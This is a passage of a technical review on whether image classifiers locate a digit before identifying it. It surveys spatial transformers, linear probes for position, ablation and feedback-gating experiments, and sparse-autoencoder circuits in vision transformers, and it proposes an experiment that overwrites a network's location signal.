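When a network computes an explicit location, an experimenter can test directly whether the class decision follows it. For an image with a 3 on the left and a 7 on the right, the experimenter can overwrite the location so that the crop contains only the 3, record the answer, and then move the crop to the 7. If the decision follows the location, the answer should change from 3 to 7, although the image is the same. In a spatial transformer that crops the input, the classifier receives only the crop, so the rest of the image can affect the answer only through the choice of location.

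The test is more complicated for RAM because earlier glimpses remain in the state. The experimenter has to overwrite all the locations, not just the last one. The state also takes in the coordinates of each crop, so pairing a crop from one place with the coordinates of another would show how much each matters.

The closest published result is for RAM, whose error on 60 by 60 cluttered digits rose from 4.04% to 14.4% when its glimpses were placed at random. Mnih and colleagues don't say whether they also trained that model with random locations. If they randomised the locations only after normal training, the result shows that the trained network's decision depends on where it crops. Otherwise it shows only that learned locations are more useful than random ones.

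A location variable doesn't guarantee that the classification depends on it. cybertronai's *AIR Multi-MNIST (Attend, Infer, Repeat)*, a small unofficial version of AIR, computes the location and the appearance code side by side from the whole image. It uses the location only to decide where to draw the digit. Overwriting the location would therefore move the drawn digit without changing which digit it was. (This version counted correctly in 79.7% of its test images, but its simpler design and much smaller training set make that a poor measure of the original AIR.)

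The location can also carry information about the class. Jethani and colleagues showed that a selector and a predictor trained together can encode the answer in the choice of pixels. The same could happen with a localisation network and its classifier, which are also trained together. For example, the localisation network could place every 7 slightly left of centre in its crop. An experimenter could test for this by measuring the offset between the crop's centre and the digit's true centre for each of the ten digits. If the offset differed consistently between digits, the localisation network would already be doing part of the classification.

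When such a network misreads a digit, the crop can show which part failed. If the crop missed the digit completely, localisation failed, but if it was well placed, the classifier is probably at fault. In *What You See Is What You Transform*, Dabane, Perrinet and Daucé trained spatial transformers to find faint digits on noisy 128 by 128 images without the location labels that an earlier system of this kind had needed. In one version, the localisation network received a compressed image that was sharp in the centre and coarse at the edges, with 85% fewer values than the original. In most of the hardest cases, the crop contained the digit, but it sometimes missed completely.

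The designers built the crop into these networks, which only had to learn where to put it, so the results don't show that ordinary classifiers learn to locate a digit first. The large improvement from adding a transformer to a fully connected network suggests that the plain network had not learned an equally good procedure by itself. Before researchers can run the overwriting test on an ordinary network, they have to find a signal inside it that represents the digit's location, if one exists.

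### Which features inside the crop

Even when the location is explicit and correct, it doesn't show which features inside the crop the classifier used. For example, the largest of the four squares in a RAM glimpse is 96 pixels wide on a 100 by 100 image, so a glimpse near the centre includes about 92% of the image at low resolution. A dot drawn at the glimpse's location could suggest that the network used a small area, even though it received nearly the whole image.

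Cropping the input more tightly at least sets a firm limit on which pixels the classifier receives. Cropping feature maps doesn't, because each feature can depend on pixels outside the crop. In a network with the 2017 classifier's layers, a second-layer feature at the edge of the crop would depend on a patch 10 pixels wide, part of which could lie outside the crop. In a vision transformer, where patches exchange information in every layer, a feature inside the crop could depend on the whole image.

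Recent work with vision transformers tries to restore a firm limit on which parts of the image the classifier can use. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) uses one stage to select regions from the whole image and a second to classify from those regions alone. The second stage blocks attention to and from every unselected patch in all its layers. The paper contrasts this with the more common method of computing features from the full image and masking them afterwards, which lets information from the hidden regions reach the classifier.

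*Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) measured this leakage between parts of objects. In modern pretrained vision transformers, the features at one part of an object also contained information about other parts. An attention map could therefore highlight a bird's wing when the decision was based on its head. Masking the input before a second stage reduced the leakage considerably but required roughly twice as much computation.

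Masking the input limits which pixels the classifier can use, but doesn't show which of them affected its prediction. A perfect crop of a translated MNIST digit is a 28 by 28 image with the digit in the middle, just like the original. The classifier could rely on the strokes, the gaps between them or a stray fragment of clutter, and the crop would be in the same place in each case.

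## Measuring position and identity inside trained networks

A network that explicitly crops the image stores the digit's location in a few known numbers. In an ordinary classifier, some combination of the unlabelled values in its layers might represent location. Researchers look for such a combination with a probe, a simple model trained to predict a property of the image, such as the digit's position or class, from the values in one layer. To test whether the classifier depends on that combination, they intervene, changing the values while the network runs and recording any effect on its answer.

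### Reading position with a probe

To probe a layer for horizontal position, an experimenter freezes the trained network, runs it on many images and records the layer's values as a list h, along with each digit's true position. The experimenter then chooses weights w and a constant c so that w · h + c comes as close as possible to the true position, and tests the result on new images. A probe for class has ten such sums, one per digit. Most probes are deliberately this simple because a large network could work out the position from raw pixels, so its success would reveal little about what the layer had computed.

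A weighted sum of raw pixels can reveal much about the position of a digit on a blank background. If we number the 28 columns of the image from −13.5 to 13.5 and multiply each pixel's brightness by its column number, the sign of the sum shows whether the ink lies mostly left or right of the centre, whichever digit it is. The exact position is harder to recover because the sum also depends on the amount of ink. A digit with 30 units of ink centred at column 4 gives 120, and so does a digit with 15 units at column 8. Since raw pixels already contain position information, a probe of a hidden layer has to be compared with the same probe on the pixels.

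A probe can beat the pixels and still find information that the classifier doesn't use. The 2017 classifier shows this exactly. Without padding, its second layer has 500 values, which the readout turns into ten scores, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Ten scores have nine independent differences. At least 491 of the layer's 500 dimensions therefore have no effect on the probabilities. If those dimensions contained a perfect record of the digit's location, a probe would find it, and an experimenter could erase it without changing any probability. (This calculation follows from the layer sizes and isn't in the 2017 paper.)

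A failed probe isn't conclusive either, because the layer may encode position in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

The strong two-stage account requires a location signal that is independent of class. An experimenter can check for this by training the probe on the digits 0 to 4 and testing it on 5 to 9. If accuracy drops sharply on the new digits, the probe has relied on features that mix position with shape. But good accuracy doesn't establish the strong account, since the sum over pixel columns would also locate new digits.

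### Changing the values

The simplest intervention is ablation, which sets a unit's value to zero, or to its average over many images, and measures how much worse the network performs. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace how researchers, mainly those studying language models, shifted from attention maps toward this method. Earlier work had found that very different attention patterns could produce the same prediction, and that the heads with the largest average weights weren't always the ones the network's performance depended on. Ablating a head tests that dependence directly. Zeroing a unit can feed the network values that never occur in normal operation, a problem that masked images share. Using the average makes this less likely.

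Redundancy can hide a component's role. Suppose two units both have the value 1 when the digit is on the left, and the next layer uses whichever is larger. Ablating either unit alone doesn't change the output, but ablating both would. Kadem and Zheng list this among the method's weaknesses. Redundancy is likely to be a problem in a digit classifier because a digit usually falls within the receptive fields of several units.

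Ablation also doesn't show how the network used a signal. If removing a candidate location signal lowers accuracy, the signal may have selected a region or contributed directly to the class scores. Replacing the signal with the value it would have for a digit somewhere else is more informative, because a signal that selects a region should then make the network favour evidence from the new location.

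### Position in convolutional features

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether convolutional networks encode position in the image, even though each filter applies the same weights everywhere. They froze two networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, VGG16 and ResNet-152, and trained a small convolutional probe on feature maps from five depths. For every photograph, the probe had to produce the same image, which brightened steadily from left to right, so each pixel's target value was its horizontal position.

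The table gives the rank correlation between the probe's output and the target, where 1 means a perfect match in order and 0 means no relation.

| Input to the probe | Left to right, photographs | Top to bottom, photographs | Left to right, black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.012 | 0.131 | 0.0 |
| VGG16 features | 0.742 | 0.816 | 0.751 |
| ResNet-152 features | 0.933 | 0.951 | 0.987 |

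The networks' features contain coordinates that the probe can't get from pixels, even when the image is entirely black. The main source is zero padding. When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from VGG16 but kept its trained weights, the left-to-right correlation fell to 0.381. Disturbing a trained network could account for some of that drop, but a second test also suggests that padding provides position information. Adding one pixel of padding to the probe itself raised its score on raw pixels from 0.012 to 0.274, and adding two raised it to 0.397. This test also shows that a probe can supply the information it is meant to detect.

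Position was easier to extract from deeper blocks. When the probe was given features from one block of VGG16 at a time, the left-to-right correlation rose from 0.101 for the first block to 0.657 for the last. The number of feature maps may explain part of this rise, since the last block has eight times as many as the first. But the correlation still rose from 0.610 to 0.657 between the final two blocks, which have equal numbers of maps. The scores also depend on the width of the probe's filter. With features from all five blocks, the correlation was 0.542 with a filter one pixel wide and 0.828 with one seven pixels wide.

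VGG16's features held more position information when the network was trained for tasks other than classification. A copy trained to mark the most noticeable object in a photograph scored 0.969, and one trained to label every pixel with an object type scored 0.982, compared with 0.742 for the copy trained to classify. So training a network to classify does not seem to make it keep all the position information it could.

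Islam and colleagues found that the probe made its largest errors on faces, people, animals and other objects, particularly with ResNet features. They take this interference as a sign that the networks encode what and where jointly. This is only weak evidence for the joint account, because the probe measured the coordinates of the frame, not the position of an object, and a black image has no object to locate. Islam and colleagues also didn't change the position information to see whether the classification changed.

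Object position can also become easier to decode with depth. Thorat, Aldegheri and Kietzmann (2021), in *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks*, cite an earlier study of the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the monkey visual system. Category, position, size and pose were all easier to decode there than in earlier areas. A network trained only to categorise objects showed the same pattern. If position and category become easier to decode together, there is no layer where localisation ends and identification begins. But probes alone can't rule out a gate operating inside such a network.

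### Which layers matter when digits shift

In *Discrete Deep Feature Extraction*, Wiatowski, Tschannen and colleagues (2016) measured which layers a classifier uses when digits move. Their network used fixed wavelet filters, which respond to horizontal, vertical and diagonal changes in brightness, so training didn't affect its features. A random forest of 30 decision trees then classified the digits using features from all the layers. At each branch, a tree compares one feature with a threshold. A feature's importance is the share of the total reduction in class mixing that comes from branches using that feature.

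They trained one forest on ordinary MNIST digits and another on digits shifted at random by up to 4 pixels in each direction, with 1,000 training images per digit. The error rate was 4.2% without shifts and 9.6% with them. For comparison, they also trained forests to estimate the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth in photographs of faces. The table gives the total importance of the features in each layer.

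| Layer | Centred digits | Shifted digits | Position of the left eye | Position of the mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (blurred input) | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0.426 | 0.094 | 0.629 | 0.490 |
| 2 | 0.337 | 0.280 | 0.261 | 0.388 |
| 3 | 0.192 | 0.622 | 0.090 | 0.108 |

Shifting the digits moved most of the importance to the deepest layer, while locating parts of a face relied mainly on layer 1. Wiatowski and colleagues explain this with their theory of the network. Average pooling makes deeper features less sensitive to shifts, which helps with naming a digit, but locating an eye requires features that move with it in small steps. The number of features also differs between layers, which can affect a layer's total importance. However, the same features were available for centred and shifted digits, so this doesn't explain the difference between their results.

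This is compatible with the finding that position becomes easier to extract with depth, because the experiments measured different things. The probe on VGG16 recovered a smooth map of the whole frame, which spreads inward from the borders as layers are added. The forests' task depended on the fine position of something inside the image, which pooling blurs. A feature that contains position information can also have low importance if another feature contains it more precisely.

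The results do not specifically support either account. No forest both located and identified the same object, so the table does not establish that early layers locate objects and late layers identify them. The digit forests also received all the layers at once and did not need to use one layer's output to select from another's. A pooled network would also favour features that change little when a digit moves.

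### A network with feedback

The experiment by Thorat and colleagues comes much closer to testing a gate. They trained a recurrent network on 100-by-100-pixel images, each containing one intact object from 20 categories (the ten MNIST digits and ten kinds of clothing). Seven other objects, each cut into nine blocks and shuffled, served as clutter. The intact object could be in any of four quadrants, in either of two orientations and at either of two sizes.

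The network has two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer, and processes each image in four steps. From the second step on, later layers send feedback to earlier ones and to the image itself. The feedback changes each unit according to the rule

new value = (value from the layer below, after the rectifier) × (1 + feedback)

Feedback of 0 leaves the value unchanged, 1 doubles it, and −1 sets it to zero. The last layer covers the whole image, so its feedback can reduce values in one region based on what is in another. The rule therefore provides the kind of gate that the strong two-stage account requires, though the network must still learn to use it that way.

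The five trained copies averaged 81.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 5%. Thorat and colleagues fitted linear probes for the object's location, orientation and size, each of which has two possible values, so guessing gives 50%. Averaged over the properties and all the layers, the probes' accuracy rose from 65.2% at the first step to 73.0%, 82.5% and 84.9% at the later ones. The images were cluttered, which makes this more impressive than it would be for a digit on a blank background, where a weighted sum of pixels is enough to distinguish left from right. The object's category also became easier to decode with each step, so the network didn't finish locating the object before it began to identify it. The clutter visibly faded in the image layer.

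For the intervention, they ran the network on an image but replaced the feedback to one layer with feedback from a version in which the object was in a different place. Almost any replacement might reduce accuracy, so they also made a control. They took the difference between the original and replacement feedback, kept its size, and rotated it in a random direction. They then calculated

functional importance = (accuracy with control − accuracy with wrong location) / original accuracy

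In a hypothetical example, if accuracy were 80% originally, 76% with the control change and 60% with the wrong location, the importance would be 0.2. A value above zero means that giving the network the wrong location reduced accuracy more than an equally large but less systematic change did.

Location had this effect in the feedback to the image at the third and fourth steps, which is also when most of the clutter faded. In the feedback to the convolutional layers, orientation, size and category mattered as well as location. Removing the fully connected layer's feedback to itself didn't reduce accuracy. The effects appear only in a graph, without exact values.

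The image-layer result is good evidence for something like a strong two-stage mechanism in a classifier. Feedback there can only brighten or dim pixels, and its information about location affected the answer. The feedback to the convolutional layers fits a joint account better, because it contained both location and category and could act on each feature map separately.

The network's design helped, though. Thorat and colleagues also trained a version that added the feedback instead of multiplying it. Probes found location in it about as well, but the clutter faded less. So two networks with equally readable location information can use it differently, and a probe would miss that difference. Suppressing some regions was also useful for the cluttered images, but not for the 2017 images.

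Thorat and colleagues suggest that residual blocks, which contain skip connections, may let a network without feedback refine its answer much as a network with feedback does. The 2017 classifier has neither residual blocks nor feedback.

### Position features in vision transformers

Individual units in a vision transformer often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to separate these responses. Sparse autoencoders perform dictionary learning, the method Anthropic's team used on its digit networks. Each pattern they extract is called a feature, and researchers interpret it by examining the image patches that activate it most.

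They analysed three transformers: one trained to classify ImageNet photographs, DINOv2, and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. People labelled about 6,600 features across all the layers. Early features mostly represented colours, lines and small patterns, and later ones represented objects and their parts. One early feature responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fitted inside a single patch. Its response therefore depended on both shape and position relative to the patch grid, much as a strided convolution responds differently when a digit moves by one pixel.

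Kim and colleagues also found position detectors, features that respond to where a patch is. In early layers, some were active only for one row, one column or one patch. In deeper layers they covered broader areas, and together the detectors covered the whole image. The transformer classifier therefore has explicit position features, although its training labels did not include positions. These features would be active even if the patch were blank, so a signal for a digit's location would have to combine them with evidence of ink.

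One feature in the supervised transformer, active on the left side of an object, looks more like a candidate. Kim and colleagues traced its circuit, the set of earlier features that contribute most to it. Two narrow position detectors in the first layer fed a broader one in the next, which contributed to the left-side feature along with other inputs. If the feature responds to the left side of any object, it could help a network locate objects regardless of class. But the circuit explains only how the feature arises, not whether it controls which region's evidence counts.

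Their method of building circuits makes such control hard to detect. They use gradients to estimate how much each feature affects the features in the next layer, average every feature over all the patches, and leave the attention mechanism out of the diagram. Averaging makes a circuit small enough to understand, but it also removes the information needed to test for gating, because a diagram of averages can't show that evidence on the left passed through while evidence on the right did not.

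Within those limits, the circuits account for much of the classifier's behaviour. Faithfulness is the share of the correct class's score that remains when only the circuit's features keep their values. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, it was 94.1% for the supervised transformer, compared with 30.2% for circuits of randomly chosen features. A separate test of the connections was less clear-cut. Removing a circuit's features from one layer reduced the activity of its later features by 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% for random circuits.

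The example circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple begins with features for green. Features for round shapes appear in the seventh layer, become features for round fruit, and combine with colour in a feature specific to Granny Smiths. None of the top three features in any layer locates the apple before it is identified. This fits a joint or pooled account better than a two-stage one, but showing only three features per layer could easily leave out a location signal, and the network hardly needs one to identify a single large apple.

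Kim and colleagues found features that shouldn't matter in a classifier's circuits for seven classes, and ablated them. For example, the classifier had come to rely on graffiti to recognize freight cars, because graffiti often appears on the freight cars in ImageNet. After the ablation, a score for how well the network distinguished real members of a class from images with only the misleading feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904 (1 would be perfect), while overall accuracy went from 84.9% to 84.8%. An experimenter could ablate position detectors in the same way. A better test would be to replace a detector for the left of the image with one for the right, and check whether evidence from the right began to affect the classification.

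*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) describes two stages in transformers that compare objects: a perceptual stage, which extracts each object's features, and a relational stage, which compares the objects. The task is to judge a relation rather than classify an object, and neither stage corresponds to finding a digit before reading it. Comparing two objects also requires binding, which means keeping track of which features belong to which object. If an image contains a thick 3 and a thin 7, the network has to keep "thick" with the 3. A network could correctly name a single digit on a blank background without any mechanism for binding. The relational result therefore supports neither account of digit classifiers.

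### Overwriting a location signal

The overwriting test for networks with an explicit crop would also determine whether a candidate location signal controls which digit an ordinary classifier reports. Given an image with a 3 on the left and a 7 on the right, the experimenter would change only that signal and record whether the answer switches from 3 to 7.

The 2017 classifier can't show this effect, because its readout only adds up evidence. A change to its second layer that turned the answer into 7 would push the answer towards 7 just as strongly if the digit on the right were a 4. The experiment needs a network with a layer that covers the whole image and then at least one more layer of rectifiers before the readout. The photograph classifier from the same paper, which has two large fully connected layers, would be suitable if retrained on translated digits.

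A probe can supply the candidate signal. If the probe's prediction is p = w · h + c and the experimenter wants it to be t, the smallest change to the layer that achieves this is

h′ = h + (t − p) · w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. For example, with w = (3, 4), c = 0 and h = (1, 2), the prediction is 11. To make it 36, the formula adds (3, 4) to the layer's values, giving (4, 6), and the prediction is then 3 × 4 + 4 × 6 = 36. This changes as little as possible apart from the predicted position. However, the probe's direction may be one the classifier ignores, so a null result would be weak evidence against a gate.

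The other option is to copy the candidate values from a second image, as Thorat and colleagues did with feedback. This keeps the values realistic but could copy a digit's identity along with its location. The experimenter can detect this by putting a third digit in the second image, say a 5 on the right, so that each possible answer has a different explanation.

| Answer after copying from the image of a 5 | Most likely explanation |
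|---|---|
| 3, as before | The copied values don't select the region, or other values still indicate the left |
| 7 | The copied values indicate a location, and the network classifies what is there |
| 5 | The copied values contain the digit's identity |
| Any other digit | The change disrupted the network in general |

A single change from 3 to 7 could be luck. If disruption made the network choose at random among the nine other digits, one in nine of the changed answers would be 7. The experimenter should therefore test all 90 ordered pairs of different digits, with a random change of the same size as a control. Another check is to point the signal at a blank area. With a strong gate, confidence in the 3 should then fall without any other digit gaining consistently.

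The two digits also need similar amounts of ink. In Wolff and Wolff (2022), *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, a ResNet-18 learned classes defined by pairs of features, such as a plus sign with a blue circle, and was then tested on images that combined features from different classes. It tended to choose the class whose feature covered more pixels, and swapping the sizes of the large and small features reversed its preferences. A network could likewise choose a thick 8 over a thin 1 regardless of the location signal. Matching the ink and testing each pair again with the digits' positions swapped would keep this preference from being mistaken for a gate or hiding one.

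Thorat and colleagues ran much of this experiment, including the wrong location signal and a control of equal size. But their images contained only one intact object, so when the feedback indicated the wrong quadrant, the network had only scrambled clutter to classify there. They measured how much accuracy fell, but not which category the network predicted instead. Putting a second intact digit in that quadrant and recording how often the network predicted it would make their test decisive, at least for a network with feedback.
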